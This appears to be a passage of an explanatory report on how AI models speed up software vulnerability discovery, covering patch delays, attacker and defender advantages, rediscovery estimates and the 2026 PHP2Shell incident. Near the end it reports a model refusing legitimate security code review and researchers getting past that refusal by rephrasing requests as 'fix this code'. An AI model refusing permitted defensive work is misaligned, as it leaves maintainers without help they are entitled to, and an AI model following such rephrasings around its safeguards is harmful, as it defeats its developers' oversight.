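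Sending a finished patch helps, but a maintainer still has to decide whether to trust it. In *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs*, Higgins quotes Phil Estes, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, who says working with the existing project is the tricky part because open source has always depended on trust. Fifty patches from an unfamiliar company may be useful, but the maintainer will be responsible for the code long after the company has moved on.

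Large software makers can afford more people, and some have fixed flaws quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (2026) reports that Chrome's developers found and fixed 1,072 bugs in June. These fixes leave customers with more updates to install. In TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026), Gunnar Hellekson, a manager at the Linux company Red Hat, estimates that Fortune 500 companies take over 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw. He also says that every company has a growing backlog. Red Hat sells help with this problem, so the estimate isn't neutral.

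Red Hat and its owner IBM have announced Project Lightwell, a $5 billion effort with 20,000 engineers to find flaws and distribute tested patches. The security company Chainguard has committed 100 engineers and $50 million, and wants to take over software that nobody else will maintain. None of the companies has yet shown how many additional flaws it can fix.

Companies can also reduce the work by deciding which updates are urgent. Tuskira recommends asking whether the faulty code runs, who can reach it, whether anyone is attacking it and whether another defence already blocks the exploit. A company with the chat server on 1,200 machines might find that outsiders can reach only 30 of them and update those first. This requires an accurate record of where the server runs, including copies hidden inside other products.

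## Which side does faster discovery favour?

A newly found flaw helps whoever acts on it first. Attackers need a working exploit and some unpatched machines, while defenders must patch every machine that matters. The disagreement about who benefits is partly about timing, since some people who expect defenders to win eventually also expect attackers to gain first.

### The case for defenders

Carlini and colleagues base their optimism on the history of fuzzing. When large-scale fuzzers first appeared, people worried that attackers would use them to find flaws faster. Attackers did, but fuzzing is now a routine part of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to follow the same course "eventually".

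A software company also knows more about its own product than an attacker does. It has the source code, the history of past fixes and the people who wrote the program, whereas an attacker often has only the processor instructions. This advantage never existed for open-source software, and it is shrinking for other software because Mythos Preview can analyse programs without their source code.

AI companies can add to these advantages by giving defenders a new model first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. OpenAI calls the time before attackers get similar tools the "Defender's Window", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026).

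The most lasting advantage may come from checking code before release. If the chat server's programmers had run a model on the name-change routine before anyone installed it, they could have added the missing check without sending out an update or giving attackers two versions to compare. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, hopes such checks will make new software safer within two or three years. In Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026), he cites Rob Joyce, formerly of the US National Security Agency, who has compared the large number of flaws now being found to a forest fire that clears out old software. But the checks take time. Willison says the database PostgreSQL came out two months later than usual in 2026, mainly because its developers had to handle many AI-reported issues.

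The comparison with fuzzing is weak in one respect, though, because a fuzzer gives an attacker only a crash, and an expert used to need days or weeks to turn a crash into an exploit. Models now do much of that work too, so defenders have lost a delay that protected them while they learned to use fuzzers. Carlini and colleagues accept that attackers could gain in the short term, especially if AI companies release their models carelessly.

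### The case for attackers

An attacker needs only one way in. If the chat server has 100 flaws and its maintainers fix 95, an attacker with a 10% chance of finding each of the other five has a 41% chance of finding at least one. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face's engineers wrote that agents let an attacker test more paths and replace failed ones faster, which makes ordinary weaknesses more harmful to defenders. This argument is weaker when an attack needs several steps to succeed, because the defender then has to block only one of them.

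Attackers also need very little information to get started. Willison describes what happened to Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml. About ten minutes after a security patch went up for discussion, his website began receiving requests that tested for that kind of flaw. Madhavapeddy considers a week or two a reasonable time to prepare a release, so attackers may have most of that period to exploit a flaw before the fix is out.

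Owners then take time to install the release. Daniel says most businesses used to test each patch exhaustively because they accepted no risk of breaking anything. Now they have to weigh, say, a 1% chance of a breakdown against an attack that could cost $50 million. Some devices will never get the update. In Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), the computer forensics expert Hal Pomeranz predicts "a long tail" of trouble from flaws in the web language PHP because so many devices and forgotten applications contain it.

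The cryptographer Matthew Green similarly argues that AI can produce surprises far faster than people can replace an encryption standard, so the replacement has to be ready beforehand.

### An illustration of patch delay

The following numbers are invented. Suppose 1,000 organisations run the chat server, and half of the remaining unpatched servers get the update every 20 days. After *t* days, the share still exposed is

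0.5^(*t*/20).

If an exploit is ready after 30 days, 35% of the servers, or about 354, are still exposed. If it is ready after one day, 97%, or about 966, are exposed. The attacker can reach nearly three times as many servers even though the flaw, the patch and the owners' habits are the same. Owners would have to update half of the remaining servers every 16 hours to bring the share exposed after one day down to 35%.

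However, attackers gain little from developing exploits even faster. Cutting the time to exploit from one day to one hour raises the exposed share only from 97% to just under 100%. If exploits already appear within a day, defenders can gain much more from faster updates than attackers can from faster exploits.

The formula also assumes that every server eventually gets the update. If 100 of the 1,000 are inside forgotten devices that nobody updates, the exposed share never falls below 10%, and an exploit written a year later still works on all 100.

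### Can defenders run out of flaws to fix?

Fixing ten flaws makes a program noticeably safer if it has only a few dozen, but changes almost nothing if it has tens of thousands. Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, raised this problem in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004). Using a public database of vulnerabilities, he found no clear sign that the flaws in a given program were running out, and he couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods.

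Rescorla concluded that looking for flaws might not be worth the effort. Announcing a flaw tells attackers about it, and many owners won't install the fix in time. That harm is worth accepting if attackers would soon have found the flaw anyway, but if there are very many flaws, attackers probably wouldn't have found the same one soon.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter's *Milk or Wine* reached a more hopeful result two years later. Over the seven and a half years it covered, people reported flaws in OpenBSD's original code less and less often. Yet the flaw that Mythos Preview found in 2026 was already in OpenBSD during those years. A falling rate of discovery may mean that few flaws remain, or only that current methods have found most of the flaws they can find.

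The number that matters is therefore how many flaws attackers' tools can find, and the later finds in Firefox suggest that it grows as the tools improve. Programmers also keep adding code, so defenders have to remove old flaws faster than new ones appear.

### When two searches find the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 estimated how often different people find the same flaw. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in browsers and other widely used software. They estimated that two or more parties independently discover 15 to 20% of vulnerabilities within a year. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of about 200 zero-day exploits. They estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection each year.

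The estimates differ partly because they come from different collections of flaws. The owners of a private stockpile presumably choose flaws that are hard to find, while software projects also receive reports of easy ones. RAND also couldn't count discoveries that others kept secret.

Defensive fixes help more when attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws. Suppose defenders fix 100 flaws. If attackers would have found 6% of them within a year, the fixes take six usable flaws away from attackers, and if they would have found 50%, the fixes take away 50. Widespread use of the same few models may well increase this overlap, because a defender who runs a popular model first removes many of the flaws that attackers using that model would find. An attacker who uses a different model, or does more runs, will still find others.

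Overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose one search of the chat server finds 60 flaws and a separate search finds 50, with 30 in both. The second search found half of the first one's flaws, so it probably found about half of all flaws, which suggests a total of 100. If only three were in both, the estimate would be 1,000. Both estimates are probably too low, because any two searches tend to find the same easy flaws.

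People who run real searches rarely publish enough data for this calculation. AI Central (2026) reports that the startup depthfirst found 21 unknown flaws in FFmpeg in June for about $1,000, after Anthropic had spent about ten times as much searching the same program. Anthropic hasn't published a full list of its FFmpeg findings, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 21 it had already found.

However, keeping a flaw secret is riskier when different people often find the same flaws. At a constant rediscovery rate of 17% a year, the chance that somebody else finds a flaw during a ten-week wait for the patch is about 4%. At 80% a year, it is about 27%.

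### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP runs about 70% of the websites whose programming language is known, including those built with WordPress. In October 2026 its developers fixed two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Both are new instances of known kinds of memory error, and both involve PHP stopping partway through a request, usually because it has run out of memory. In one, PHP treats half-prepared data as complete. In the other, it keeps a reference to memory it has released, and a later request uses that reference.

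PHP's developers had known about the underlying problem since 2024 but hadn't found a way to exploit or fix it. Ryan Austin of Calif, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, found a way to exploit it. Sagi Tzadik of Wiz, a security company that Google owns, came across the problem while investigating something else. According to UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*, which summarises a report in TIME, he asked an agent whether a weakness in WordPress could also be used against Drupal, another program for building websites. Eight hours later the agent reported that it couldn't make this work but had found a problem in PHP. Tzadik at first thought the model was wrong.

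The main events, with times in UTC, were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August | Austin finds several possible attacks |
| 11 August | Calif reports the first flaw to PHP |
| 15 August | PHP's developers confirm that Calif's exploit works |
| 19 August | Wiz finds its first PHP flaw |
| 21 August | Calif sends PHP a second report |
| 24 August | Wiz reports its findings to PHP |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack on a decoy server |
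| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers appear on public forums |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces the release and brings it forward by a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its exploit |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon records the first of a series of attempts |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The company Chainguard publishes software containing the fix |
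| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the patches |

Published accounts disagree on several of these dates. *PHP2Shell* (2026), advice from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, says PHP received the first report on 1 August. OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje que mueve el 70%* (2026) follows Calif's timeline, in which Austin found possible attacks on 1 August and Calif reported a flaw on 11 August. OpenAI says Austin identified the exploitable flaw on 11 August. The law firm probably mistook the date of the first promising result for the date of the report.

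TIME places Tzadik's experiment in early August, while Wiz dates its discovery to 19 August. Part of the gap may be the several days Wiz's researchers spent working out what the agent had found. Either way, Calif reported its flaw before Wiz did. Wiz says PHP acknowledged the reports on 21 September and then began a coordinated fix, which is consistent with the confirmation on 15 August if Wiz means its own reports and the joint work that followed.

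Accounts of the leak disagree about the planned release date. The forum post correctly gave it as 22 October. The PHP Foundation says it had planned the release for that day until the leak, and the chief executive of the security company watchTowr also gave the date as Thursday, which was 22 October, in TechRadar's *Website admins across the world bracing for impact* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* treats the post's date as a mistake, apparently because the magazine relied on PHP's revised schedule.

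IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* says technical details and a working exploit leaked on 20 October. The Foundation says the original leak contained no technical details, though Calif's video revealed a few that evening. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* says a tool named after the flaws first appeared in the traffic Fastly monitors at 03:59 the next morning. Outsiders were therefore testing exploits within about half a day of learning that the flaws existed. Many of these exploits may have failed, since Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* says the ones that circulated before the patch did not work.

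The attempt on 17 October came before all of this. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaws. Somebody may have leaked the details privately, since about 15 people had worked on the fix. But an attacker could also have found the problem without a leak, as two security companies did by different routes in one month. The Foundation's director says nobody reported exploitation before the fix. That is compatible with the 17 October attempt, which targeted a decoy and may not have worked on a real server.

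Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the release and millions soon after it. Not all such traffic is hostile. Fastly recorded about 250,000 requests from tools named after PHP2Shell, about a third of which the senders labelled as defensive checks. In the first confirmed success, on another decoy, the attackers read the server's memory and used what they learned to run a command. By mid-November, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts thought the danger had been exaggerated because the exploit is hard to use on live sites. Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) reports that suspected China-linked hackers had used the exploit to enter a network affiliated with the US government.

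Defenders benefited from finding the flaws first. They had about ten weeks to write a difficult fix. About nine hours before the release, Cloudflare turned on filters that blocked known attacks, which protected customers who hadn't updated. Defence still caused disruption. Britain took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*.

Updates then spread slowly. Cybernews cites an estimate by the company Censys that PHP2Shell had exposed over 50 million servers and that more than half were still unpatched four weeks after the release. In the chat-server illustration, only about 37% would still have been unpatched by then. The real share is uncertain because outside scans often misjudge whether a server has the fix. But Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026) says nearly 73% of PHP installations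 were running versions that were no longer officially supported. PHP published emergency patches for some of these versions, but not for 7.3 or earlier.

PHP's developers patched another 18 flaws on 19 November, seven of them critical, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Several again involved PHP using memory after releasing it. All 18 need unusual settings or setups, as one would expect if researchers find the most dangerous flaws first. Jake Williams of the consultancy Hunter Strategy expects more old flaws to surface but says "there’s only so much of this low-hanging fruit". One month of patches is too little evidence to show whether he is right.

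### How much time does restricted access buy?

AI companies can refuse to sell a model to someone, or watch how customers use it. They lose that control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Britain's AI Security Institute estimates that two leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks.

Anthropic's comparison, which Willison quotes, fits that estimate. On 100 randomly chosen tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%. Opus 4.6 and the previous GLM model never did. Anthropic published the result less than six months after it announced Mythos Preview.

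A lead of four to seven months is barely enough to fix a single flaw everywhere. Tuskira estimates that three to five months pass between a private report and the installed fix. If so, a defender with a four-month lead has at most one month to find the flaw, and a defender with a seven-month lead has two to four months. Restricting the model helps much more if maintainers are ready to patch when they receive access.

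Restrictions on the strongest models also do little about flaws that widely available models can find. Austin says he attacked PHP using only models and tools available to anyone, so an attacker with similar skill could have done the same. Restrictions matter more for tasks that weaker models can't do, such as escaping V8's sandbox in the spring tests.

Some defenders have to work with weaker tools. Madhavapeddy wanted to test how easily an agent could find a flaw from a hint. Claude Fable refused, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that is equally available to attackers.

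Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, criticised the US government's export controls on Claude Fable 5 for similar reasons. When researchers asked the model to review code for security issues, it refused. They then asked it to "fix this code" and, after several manual steps, turned its answers into scripts that tested the patches. The government treated this as a way around the model's safeguards. Moussouris argues that defenders need a model to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, and that removing this ability would make the model worse at repairing code.

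Programmes such as Patch the Planet partly remedy this, because outside specialists can bring strong models to projects that lack the money or staff to use them well. The PHP Foundation, which has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, had asked for the audit in which Calif found the flaw. A small project that no programme has chosen still has to rely on whatever models its maintainers can get.
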